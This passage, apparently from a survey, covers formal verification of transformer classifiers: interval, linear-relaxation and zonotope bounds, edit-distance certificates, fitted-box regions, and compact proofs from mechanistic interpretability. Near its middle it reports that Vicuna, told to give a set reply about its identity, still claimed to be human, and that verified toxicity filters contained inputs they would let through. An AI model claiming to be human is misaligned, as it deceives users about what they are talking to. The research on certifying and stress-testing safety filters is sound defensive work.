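A linear layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight, whereas attention multiplies two numbers that can both change with the input. The interval rule for a product takes the smallest and largest of the four products of the endpoints as its bounds, which ignores any connection between the factors. If both factors are the same number between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but the rule gives −1 to 1.

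Softmax has a similar problem. A position's weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$u'_c=\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{\ell_j}}.$$

If the scores at two positions both lie between 0 and 1, each attention weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The weights always add up to 1, but the interval rules treat them as independent and so allow sums from 0.54 to 1.46. If the value at both positions is exactly 10, attention must return 10, but the interval bound on its output runs from about 5.4 to 14.6.

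Attention also spreads the uncertainty. After one layer, a change to a single word can affect every position in the text, so the next layer has uncertain queries, keys and values throughout. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with depth, and that on BERT, a widely used language model, they became too loose to give any certificate.

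### Linear relaxations

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first verification method for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. Their verifier bounds each quantity in the network between two linear functions of the input. These functions preserve relationships between quantities that intervals lose. In the small network above, the verifier would add $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ to get $2x_1$, and so find the true minimum.

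Operations that are not linear need a relaxation, meaning a pair of linear functions that enclose the operation over the range in question. For a product of $x\in[\ell_x,u_x]$ and $y\in[\ell_y,u_y]$, Shi and colleagues use

$$\ell_y x+\ell_x y-\ell_x\ell_y\;\le\;xy\;\le\;u_y x+\ell_x y-\ell_x u_y.$$

The left inequality holds because $(x-\ell_x)(y-\ell_y) \ge 0$, and the right one because $(x-\ell_x)(u_y-y) \ge 0$. The method splits softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bounds each step above and below in turn.

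The verifier can bound the output in terms of the words by substituting backwards from the output, one layer at a time. This gives tight bounds but is slow for attention, where every position depends on every other. The team therefore carried the bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through the rest. On small one-layer models that classify Yelp reviews, this cut verification time from about 140 seconds to about 25, with almost no loss of precision.

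They also let the embedding of one word move anywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its original position, rather than only to the embeddings of synonyms. They looked for the certified radius, the largest $\varepsilon$ for which they could prove that the label stays the same. The table shows average certified radii for straight-line distance on ten sentences from each dataset. SST is the collection of film-review sentences that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues also used. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the label.

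| Dataset | Attention layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer made the interval radius hundreds of times smaller. The radius from linear relaxation shrank far less, but with three layers it was still on average only 7% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word on Yelp and 29% on SST. Loose bounds may explain only part of this gap, because a closer point that corresponds to no word may change the label.

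These models had four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), vectors of 256 numbers in the attention layers and 512 units in the other layers. A three-layer model had about 1.6 million weights, not counting the word embeddings. The team trained the models from scratch and removed part of the normalisation step to tighten the bounds. They left out BERT because the methods of the time could not compute tight bounds for such models.

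### Zonotopes and adjustable bounds

A zonotope is another way to keep track of shared causes. It writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of noise symbols, each of which can be any number between −1 and 1. The box from the earlier example becomes

$$x_1=0.85+0.15\,\epsilon_1,\qquad x_2=0.05+0.15\,\epsilon_2.$$

Adding $x_1+x_2$ to $x_1-x_2$ cancels $\epsilon_2$ and leaves $1.70+0.30\,\epsilon_1$, whose minimum is the correct 1.4. Multiplying two such expressions produces terms like $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$, which the format cannot represent, so the verifier replaces them with a new symbol and loses some precision.

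In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended zonotopes to the distances used for embeddings and worked out rules for softmax and for the products in attention. They report average certified radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method's. Their verifier, DeepT, was also the first to certify transformers on long texts in which any word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking each variant individually would have taken a hundred to a thousand times as long.

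Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) later rated DeepT's precision lower. Their paper, *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, describes DeepT as much more efficient than the backward method of Shi and colleagues, but no more precise. The two assessments may use different baselines, since Shi and colleagues tested both a slow, fully backward version and the faster mixed one. *GaLileo* (2024) improves on the mixed version by enclosing softmax as a whole instead of step by step. Its radii were up to 3.24 times larger on Yelp and SST, at a similar running time.

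Huang, Wei and colleagues revisited the bounds on products. A second lower bound for $xy$ follows from the fact that $(u_x-x)(u_y-y)$ cannot be negative. Averaged over the whole range, it is exactly as tight as the first, but at a particular point one can be much tighter than the other. If $x$ and $y$ both range from −1 to 1, then at $x=y=1$ the first bound is −3 and the second is 1, the exact value. At $x=y=-1$ the two values are swapped. Always using the same bound may therefore give a poor result at the input that matters most, the one closest to changing the label.

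Any weighted average of the two bounds is also a valid bound, so a bad weighting makes the result looser but never unsound. The team's verifier adjusts the weighting for every product to raise the lower bound on the final score, using the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

They tested this on retrained models with one to three attention layers and the same widths as before. The adjustable bounds gave a larger radius in more than 85% of cases, but the gain was usually small. With three layers, the average radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. Across all models and distance measures, the average gains ranged from 0.3% to 10%. The absolute radii are not comparable with those in the table above, because the models and sentences differ. A single check on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older method. Finding a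 radius takes about 15 checks, so finding it for one word in one sentence could take 25 minutes.

Depth remains a problem for newer methods. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment on a small synthetic transformer with four layers. When the verifier passed a shape related to the zonotope through the layers in sequence, it certified 12.5% of the queries at layer 2 and none at layer 3, even for very small changes. A different construction recovered the lost certificates, but it estimates one of its error terms from 30 sampled points. It is therefore weaker than a deterministic proof, because the largest error may lie at an unsampled point.

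### Insertions and deletions

All of the methods above replace words or move their embeddings, which leaves the length of the text unchanged, but typing errors often add or remove a character. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Intervals handle this distance badly because an insertion shifts everything after it, and if any character may appear at any position, the box they form contains every text of that length.

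Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid boxes altogether. They compute a Lipschitz constant $G$, a limit on how much one edit can change the margin, which is the difference between the scores of the top label and another label. If the margin is $g$, the label is safe for at least

$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G}\right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.5 and $G=1$, no two edits can change the label.

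To find $G$, the team computes a constant for each layer and multiplies the constants together. Inside the network, a text is a sequence of vectors, so they use a version of the Levenshtein distance that counts an inserted vector by its length and a replaced vector by the size of the difference between the old and new vectors. During training, they divide each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. Computing a certificate then takes a single forward pass.

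Their best classifier for AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, was right on 74.8% of unaltered texts. For one edit, the team certified 38.8% of texts, compared with 29.1% using intervals. Trying every edit, up to 85,686 per text, showed that the classifier stayed right on 62.1% of texts whichever edit was made. Brute force therefore gives a better answer for one edit, but it took 29 seconds per text instead of a hundredth of a second. For two edits, brute force was too slow, and the method certified 13.9%. An attack left 46.5% correct, so the true figure is between 13.9% and 46.5%.

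The results varied widely with the length of the text. On 50 news articles from a fake-news dataset, the team certified 75.3% against two edits, but on single sentences from film reviews it never certified more than 1.8%. The constrained networks were also much less accurate on those sentences. In a separate comparison, they reached 63% to 67% accuracy, compared with 86% to 89% for ordinary training and 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

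The experiments used networks with a single convolutional layer. Extending the method to transformers is difficult because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and because changing one character can alter how the tokenizer splits the text.

### The largest models with such proofs

As of 2026, deterministic proofs about language transformers still cover only small classifiers. The largest that Huang, Wei and colleagues tested has the same dimensions as the three-layer models of Shi and colleagues, which gives it about 1.6 million weights, not counting word embeddings. They did not test larger pretrained models, citing the limits of current verification techniques and of their hardware. Even BERT's base version is dozens of times larger, and classifiers of that size have so far had to rely on certificates from random sampling. None of these proofs covers generated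 text. Jia and colleagues left open whether intervals could give useful bounds for tasks such as translation, where the output is a sequence of words.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a report on the annual competition for neural network verifiers, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list one benchmark devoted to transformers. It consists of two image classifiers with two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The task is to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range does not change the label.

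The list also includes much larger networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But difficulty also depends on how much of the input can vary, and in some tasks for that classifier, only one pixel can change. A benchmark of image generators includes networks with up to 68 million parameters, some of them transformers, but each network has only five inputs.

The only language benchmark on the list is a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Other software must first convert each sentence into 30 numbers, and a proof about the classifier does not cover that step.

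## Whether a proven region contains real sentences

The one language benchmark in the verification competition is now fairly easy for verifiers. On two of its tasks listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), most tools found a proof in under four seconds. It is harder to know what such a proof implies for the sentences people type. Casadio and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, ran controlled experiments to find out which sentences, if any, a proven region contains.

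### A correct proof about the wrong question

Because of the embedding gap, a proof about a region of vectors may not cover any sentence that someone could type. Casadio and colleagues also use the term when the encoder, the network that turns a sentence into a vector, places sentences with different meanings close together.

Their example starts from the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier labels every point in a region around this question as asking whether the chatbot is human. When the team told Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, to rephrase the question, it wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether anyone is human. If that sentence's vector lies in the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

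The team proposes reporting three measures together. Verifiability is another name for the verification success rate, the percentage of regions proved. For regions $S_1,\dots,S_l$, the other two are

$$\text{generalisability}=\frac{|V\cap(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_l)|}{|V|},\qquad \text{embedding error}=\frac{|\{i: W\cap S_i\neq\varnothing\}|}{l}.$$

$V$ contains the vectors of new rewordings that should get the label, and $W$ contains the vectors of sentences that should not. Generalisability is the share of new rewordings that fall inside some region, and embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one vector from $W$. Both are measured by counting over a sample of sentences, so only verifiability comes from a proof.

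### A small classifier on a fixed encoder

The experiments used R-U-A-Robot, the collection of variations on "Are you a robot?", and a second dataset of 2,917 queries from Reddit, 1,417 of which ask for medical advice. A chatbot that should not give such advice must first recognise these queries.

Sentence-BERT, a transformer with 22 million parameters, turned each sentence into a vector, which the team reduced to 30 numbers. A classifier with 128 hidden units and about 4,200 parameters then chose between two labels. It labelled 93.6% of the robot test questions and 94.5% of the medical ones correctly. The team verified only this classifier, because Sentence-BERT was too large.

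Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) had already released the software for this work as *ANTONIO*, a Python library that generates rewordings, builds regions around their vectors, trains the classifier and writes out the verification problem in the competition's standard format. A user can change any of these steps separately, for instance to run two verifiers on the same regions.

The team built regions only around the sentences the classifier is supposed to catch, because the other sentences have no meaning in common and missing a question about identity or medicine matters more than raising a false alarm.

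### Small regions are nearly empty

The simplest region is a cube that extends a distance $\varepsilon$ from the sentence's vector in every coordinate. With 30 coordinates, a cube with $\varepsilon=0.005$ has a volume of $0.01^{30}=10^{-60}$. Making it ten times wider increases the volume by a factor of $10^{30}$.

The table compares two sizes of cube with two other kinds of region, all for a classifier trained in the ordinary way. "Proved" is the percentage of regions that ERAN, an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxations, could certify. "Inside" is the percentage of automatically generated rewordings that fell in at least one region, out of 144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones.

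| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: inside | Medical: proved | Medical: inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, $\varepsilon=0.005$ | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cubes, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| One large box, shrunk to exclude wrong sentences | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |
| A box around each sentence's rewordings | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

The small cubes have excellent results in the "proved" columns, but they contained just 10 of the 11,209 medical rewordings. The proofs therefore cover little beyond the original questions, whose labels anyone could check by running the classifier. The ANTONIO paper calls this kind of result "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Larger cubes contain many rewordings, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about those cubes.

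### Boxes fitted to rewordings

The last row of the table shows the team's main improvement. For each sentence, ANTONIO generates several rewordings, embeds them and draws the smallest box (a hyper-rectangle) that contains the resulting vectors, much as Jia and colleagues did for the synonyms of a single word. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", the rewordings include "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?" and "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" The convex hull of the vectors would fit more closely, but computing it takes too long in many dimensions.

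A box with sides parallel to the axes fits badly when the points lie along a diagonal. In two dimensions, points close to the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) need a box of area 1, most of it empty. After the axes are turned by 45 degrees, a long, thin box is enough. ANTONIO uses singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and turns the axes to match. Casadio and colleagues rotated the data for the cubes too, so the table shows the benefit of fitting boxes to rewordings but not the benefit of rotation.

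On the robot questions, boxes around word-level rewordings had about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contained more of the new rewordings and were easier to verify. With Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex, the proved share was 11.69% for the boxes and 1.79% for the cubes. On the medical questions, the boxes were built around rewordings from Polyjuice, a program that rewrites whole sentences. Their average volume was 200 times that of the larger cubes, and they were much easier to verify, but they contained hardly any more rewordings.

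The "inside" percentages probably overstate what the proofs cover. They count rewordings in every region, proved or not, so the single large box scores 50.91% even though nothing was proved about it. The rewordings also came from the same kinds of automatic edits that shaped the boxes, such as changing a verb's tense, and people's own questions may vary in other ways.

### Training against the worst point in each box

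Casadio and colleagues next trained the classifier on the most difficult points in each region. They found these points with projected gradient descent, which starts from a point in the region and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases the classifier's error. If a step leaves the region, the method moves the point back inside. The usual version works in a cube and takes equal steps in all coordinates, but they used their fitted boxes and scaled each step to the width of the box.

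After this training, Marabou proved up to 45.87% of the boxes for the robot questions and up to 83.48% for the medical ones, compared with 9.46% and 66.83% for the same boxes after ordinary training. Both of the higher figures are for boxes built from one of the mildest edits, a doubled letter as in "Arre you a robot?". Accuracy on the test questions fell by only about one percentage point.

Simply adding rewordings to the training data did not have this effect. It lowered the proved share to 44% or less on the medical boxes with doubled letters, and its results on the robot questions were mixed. In many cases, training on plain cubes with $\varepsilon=0.05$ worked almost as well as training on fitted boxes (80.21% on those medical boxes). Fitted boxes had a clearer advantage when the regions came from whole-sentence rewrites, with 82.24% proved against 66.22% for cubes.

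The choice of verifier mattered as much as the training. The table gives the results for one medical classifier and one set of Polyjuice rewordings.

| Verifier | Shape | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Box | 88.41 |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24 |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36 |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73 |
| CORA | Box | 29.10 |

α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with splitting the ReLU cases, and it was the best performer in the 2024 competition. It proved 31 percentage points more of the boxes than ERAN, so at least that many of ERAN's failures were due to loose bounds and not to a fault in the classifier. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are both complete in principle, so the gap between them presumably comes from time limits or numerical trouble. CORA's two results suggest that tighter shapes would help the other verifiers too, but neither Marabou nor α,β-CROWN accepts zonotopes.

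### How often a region contains a wrong sentence

To measure embedding error, the team mixed character and word edits with rewrites by Vicuna. They also tried larger encoders based on GPT models. This time they counted only rewordings in boxes that Marabou had proved. The table shows the best result for the smallest and the largest encoder.

| Questions | Encoder parameters | Boxes proved (%) | Rewordings in proved boxes (%) | Embedding error (%) |
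|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 22 million | 21.89 | 21.65 | 0.09 |
| Robot | 2.7 billion | 11.63 | 13.52 | 0.03 |
| Medical | 22 million | 73.47 | 70.60 | 0.00 |
| Medical | 2.7 billion | 24.92 | 25.48 | 0.00 |

With the small encoder, discarding rewordings whose vectors pointed in too different a direction from the original's raised the proved share from 15.92% to 21.89% on the robot questions and from 70.61% to 73.47% on the medical ones. The larger encoder spread the rewordings over far larger boxes, which were harder to verify.

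The 70.60% is weaker evidence about unseen questions than it appears, because the count probably includes many of the sentences used to build the boxes. In every row, the share of rewordings in proved boxes is close to the share of boxes proved, as one would expect if the rewordings were the ones that defined the boxes. The total of 15,530 medical rewordings also equals the number generated around the 989 medical training questions.

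The highest embedding error, 0.09%, means that 3 of 3,400 boxes contained a wrong sentence. One such sentence was "You a chump", an edited version of "Are you a chump?" Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels, since the dataset marks the scrambled question "are robot you you a" as not asking about identity.

But the measure would miss the problem in the team's opening example, because it checks only for edited versions of sentences that had the other label from the start. "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" came from a real question about identity, so it would count towards generalisability. If ANTONIO used this sentence to build a box, the box would contain it by construction.

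A separate check suggests that such rewrites are common. Two annotators each judged 50 of Vicuna's rewrites from each dataset. On the robot data, one annotator found that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other found 24%. On the medical data the figures were 4% and 0%, though one annotator was unsure about another 26%. They often disagreed about which rewrites were wrong. Some of the medical rewrites were odd in other ways. For example, Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Thou art bereft of thy tresses!"

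### What the proof leaves out

The complete system computes $N(E(s))$, where $E$ is the encoder, $N$ the classifier and $s$ a sentence. The proof covers only $N$. Proving that the system will catch every rewording of a question would also require showing that $E$ maps every rewording into a proved box, which nobody has done.

For a single sentence, a user can run the encoder and check whether the vector is in a proved box, but could just as easily run the classifier and read off the label. The proof is meant to add assurance about untested sentences, and for those it depends on the encoder, which is unverified and about 5,000 times the size of the verified classifier.

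Casadio and colleagues nevertheless see a use for small verified classifiers as filters in front of a chatbot. If the filter detects a question about identity or medicine, a fixed set of rules handles it instead of the language model. In tests without a filter, they instructed Vicuna to give a set reply whenever someone asked about its identity, but it still claimed to be human at least five times.

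In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied fitted boxes to filters built on much larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They trained the filters to recognise toxic text and verified only the last step, which turns a weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates into a score. Because this step has only one linear layer, the interval rule gives the exact smallest sum over a box.

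The team drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts. In all three filters, every configuration they tried contained a point that the filter would let through. They describe these points as safety holes, but they cannot turn such a point back into text, so it may not correspond to any prompt. The worst point is a corner of the box, where every coordinate takes its least favourable value. With hundreds or thousands of coordinates, a real prompt is unlikely to land there. Even a successful proof would have covered little for the largest model, because a single box around its vectors contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the team had held back for testing.

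### Does a synonym preserve the meaning?

Regions built from word swaps depend on an encoder and on the assumption that swaps preserve meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that word swaps are a poor model of sameness of meaning. A proof for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller", which means much the same thing. Swaps can also change the correct label, because many encoders place "good" and "bad" close together. If "bad" is a permitted substitute, a proof for "the movie was good" guarantees that the classifier will also label "the movie was bad" as positive.

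They also tested whether training with interval bounds helps with harder features of language. On negated film reviews, such as "This thriller movie is not very bad", a simple network was right 40% of the time with ordinary training and 38% to 42% with interval training. A convolutional network improved from 38% to as much as 50%, which is no better than guessing between two labels. On reviews that mixed praise and criticism, interval training lowered the simple network's accuracy from 47% to below 30%. BERT, without interval training, scored 79% on negation and 70% on mixed reviews.

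These results show that robustness to small changes is not a sign of understanding, but they don't contradict the certificates, which don't cover negation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a broader property based on linguistic rules, such as negating a review, that generate new texts with known labels. A model with accuracy $p$ on the original task should have an average accuracy of at least $p-\tau$ on the new texts, for a small $\tau$. This property is closer to what people want from a classifier, but an average over generated examples is a test score, and a model can pass while failing on many individual texts.

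Even synonym lists contain many words that do not fit the sentence. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is an acceptable substitute for "recommend", but "urge" belongs to another sense of the word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that uses WordNet, a dictionary of word senses. They found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. Raters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also tended to disagree that the swapped words in several attacks preserved the meaning. Attacks choose the swaps that confuse a classifier most, so a typical entry in a synonym list may fit better than these figures suggest.

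An ill-fitting substitute is less of a problem for a proof than for an attack. If "urge" is on the list, the verifier has to show that the label stays the same for one more sentence. This makes the proof harder to obtain, but the proof still covers "commend". A certificate becomes harmful only when a swap changes the correct label. Casadio and colleagues give the example that replacing "good" with "best" can do this when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

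Jia and colleagues drew their substitutes from a vector space meant to prevent such cases by keeping antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee's measurements partly support this choice. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in a space of this kind, they found no antonyms, but on average only about one synonym for any sense of the word. Jia and colleagues used shorter, filtered lists, which probably contained fewer unsuitable words.

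*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers another reply, which brings the encoder into the check. For each text $x$, someone declares a finite set $G_{\text{inv}}$ of edits that preserve the meaning and a finite set $G_{\text{sig}}$ of edits that change it, such as adding a negation or altering a quantity. The check compares

$$R_{\text{inv}}=\max_{x'\in G_{\text{inv}}}\|E(x')-E(x)\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{sig}}=\min_{x'\in G_{\text{sig}}}\|E(x')-E(x)\|.$$

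A good encoder has a small $R_{\text{inv}}$ and a large $R_{\text{sig}}$. The second condition rules out an encoder that gives every text the same vector, which would be perfectly stable but useless. In the robot example, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" would belong in $G_{\text{sig}}$, and the check would show whether the encoder places it too close to the original question. But a person has to think of the sentence and put it on the right list, and the result does not cover edits that are on neither list.

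## Proofs built on how a model works inside

Bound propagation applies the same rules to every network of a given architecture, whatever the network has learned to do. Knowing how a particular network reaches its answers often makes it possible to prove more about it with less computation. For example, if a network's output provably doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, a verifier needs to check only one ordering of each set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to discover such facts by reverse engineering the weights into an algorithm people can understand.

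Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned such discoveries into proofs about accuracy. Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and computes a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network $M$ of the given architecture,

$$C(M)\le \text{accuracy of } M.$$

Running the program on one network's weights then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy over the whole domain, whereas most of the certificates for classifiers cover only inputs near one text. The team measures a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run. A compact proof lies between two extremes. A program that always outputs 0 gives a very short proof, but only that accuracy is at least 0, while a program that tries every input finds the exact accuracy but takes as long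 as possible.

The researchers use their explanation of the network to design the program, but a wrong explanation cannot make the bound false, because the argument holds for every network of that architecture. If the explanation fits badly, the bound is too low to be useful.

### A transformer that picks the largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer with one head and uses 32-dimensional vectors. There are $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and on average the transformers get 99.92% of them right.

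The model's output depends mostly on two circuits inside the attention layer. The attention circuit sets how much weight each number in the input receives, and the copying circuit determines what each number, once weighted, contributes to the scores of the 64 possible answers. A direct path also carries the last number of the input around the attention layer, but it has little effect.

The attention circuit gives more weight to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which softmax turns into $e^{1.236}\approx3.4$ times as much weight. This pattern describes almost the whole table of attention scores, whose largest component is about 620 times the size of the next. The copying circuit then raises the score of whichever number received the weight by about 22 more than it raises the other scores on average. It is unreliable only for numbers up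 to about 6, and only about 0.01% of inputs have a maximum that small.

If the largest number is 40 and the others are 30 or less, these averages give the 40 more than 99.99% of the weight, and the network is almost certain to copy it. The input 40, 39, 39, 39 is much harder. The 40 gets about 53% of the weight and the three 39s share the rest, so the score for 40 is only about 1.5 above the score for 39. With a gap that small, a proof that uses even slightly loose bounds can easily fail.

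### From 140 trillion operations to two million

The team wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. One tries every input, one needs computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and the other 100 combine further shortcuts. The table shows the two standalone strategies and the best sub-cubic one listed. The last column gives how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the structure used in the proof were exactly right.

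| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | The network splits into attention, copying and a direct path, and order hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention grows with the number and barely depends on the last position | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |

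The cubic proof relies on a property of weighted averages. For a wrong answer $w$, let $c_w(t)$ be the lead that the copying circuit gives the right answer over $w$ when it reads the number $t$, and let $d_w$ be the lead from the direct path. Let $s(t)$ be the attention score of $t$. Leaving position aside, the right answer beats $w$ exactly when the sum of

$$A_w(t)=e^{s(t)}\bigl(c_w(t)+d_w\bigr)$$

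over the four numbers is positive. For the input 12, 33, 40, 20, this sum is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[2A_w(12)+A_w(40)+A_w(20)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[2A_w(33)+A_w(40)+A_w(20)\bigr].$$

The brackets are the sums for the inputs 12, 12, 40, 20 and 33, 33, 40, 20. If the network gets both of those right, it also gets the original right. The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it accounts for position by assuming the worst ordering. The bound drops to 95.3% because the program counts an input as wrong whenever the network fails on one of the simpler inputs derived from it, even if the network gets the original input right.

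A sub-cubic program cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it uses the attention pattern instead. Numbers well below the maximum receive little weight, so the program does not need to distinguish between them. It assumes that each one has the worst effect that any number that small has through the copying circuit. It also computes the worst cases for the copying circuit and the direct path separately, then adds them.

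Adding separate worst cases loses information, as it does with interval bounds. The program can recover some of that information when two quantities share a variable $y$ and the team knows that one depends mainly on $y$. It does this by moving that quantity's average for each $y$ into the other quantity before taking minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. Some other variants proved an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

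All 151 networks are almost equally accurate, but their bounds differ. For strategies that replace the attention table with its largest component, the bounds tended to be tighter when that component was more dominant. Gross and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give better bounds for proofs of the same length. A low bound may therefore result from a poor explanation of the network rather than from the network's own inaccuracy.

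The team chose inputs of four numbers because brute force becomes infeasible for longer ones, and they checked 604 more networks with other input lengths. The networks lack the feed-forward layers and normalisation of ordinary language models. Even in these simpler networks, the team could not find a shortcut for the copying circuit and had to multiply out its matrices in full. This may be because they do not fully understand how the circuit fits the copying of 64 numbers into 32 dimensions.

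### Small errors that nobody can explain

The most serious obstacle was the part of the weights that fits no pattern. The attention table is a product of four matrices, each close to a simple pattern plus a small remainder. When the team multiplied the matrices in full, the remainder in the product was also small. But a shorter proof has to avoid that multiplication, so it must allow for the remainders combining in the most harmful way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof therefore established nothing about accuracy.

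A sum of many small errors shows why the difference is so large. If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.3. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the total is 10. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can show that the errors cancel, and the only way to do so may be to add them up.

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why noise stays small as it passes through a network. This would be a serious problem for larger models, where errors pass through many more layers and each layer can magnify them. Researchers could understand the main algorithm perfectly and still be unable to prove much. The team suggests replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, an approach their funder, the Alignment Research Center, is also working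 on. Such an estimate might be accurate, but it would not guarantee that the errors cancel in a particular network.

### Testing rival explanations of one network

Compact proofs can also test whether an explanation is right. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that combine permutations. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and performing one rearrangement after another gives one of those 120. The network takes two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and should output their combination. Two earlier teams had reverse engineered networks of this kind and reached different explanations.

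Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. For the main type of circuit they describe, one can picture five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, which every permutation of the five objects shuffles among themselves. Each neuron works with one pair of these points. When the network adds up the neurons for all the pairs, the score of a possible answer $z$ depends only on

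$$x^{-1}\star z\star y^{-1},$$

where $\star$ combines two permutations and $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $x$. This expression is the permutation that changes nothing exactly when $z$ is the right answer. An ideal network built this way therefore has the same margin on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and one forward pass is enough to find it.

The verifier builds the ideal version from the real network's weights and computes its margin. It then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must give the right answer for that pair.

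The team ran this on 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and the advantage should grow for larger sets of permutations. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but proved nothing for about half. By examining the failures, the team discovered that many of the networks did not fit the explanation, for instance because some of the pairs of points were missing.

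They also built a verifier from one of the earlier explanations, in which each neuron treats certain blocks of permutations alike. It gave a bound of 0% for every network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and the team acknowledges that some of theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic. A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a bad one may only mean that nobody found the right proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising. (Jaburi had also worked on the permutation proofs.)

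### Attempts to automate the proofs

People had to devise each of these proofs by hand for one architecture and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to scaling and describes a way to build a proof automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network trained to rewrite the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of features from one shared list. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as the key objects in a sentence. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error at layer $l$, the proof computes

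$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l,$$

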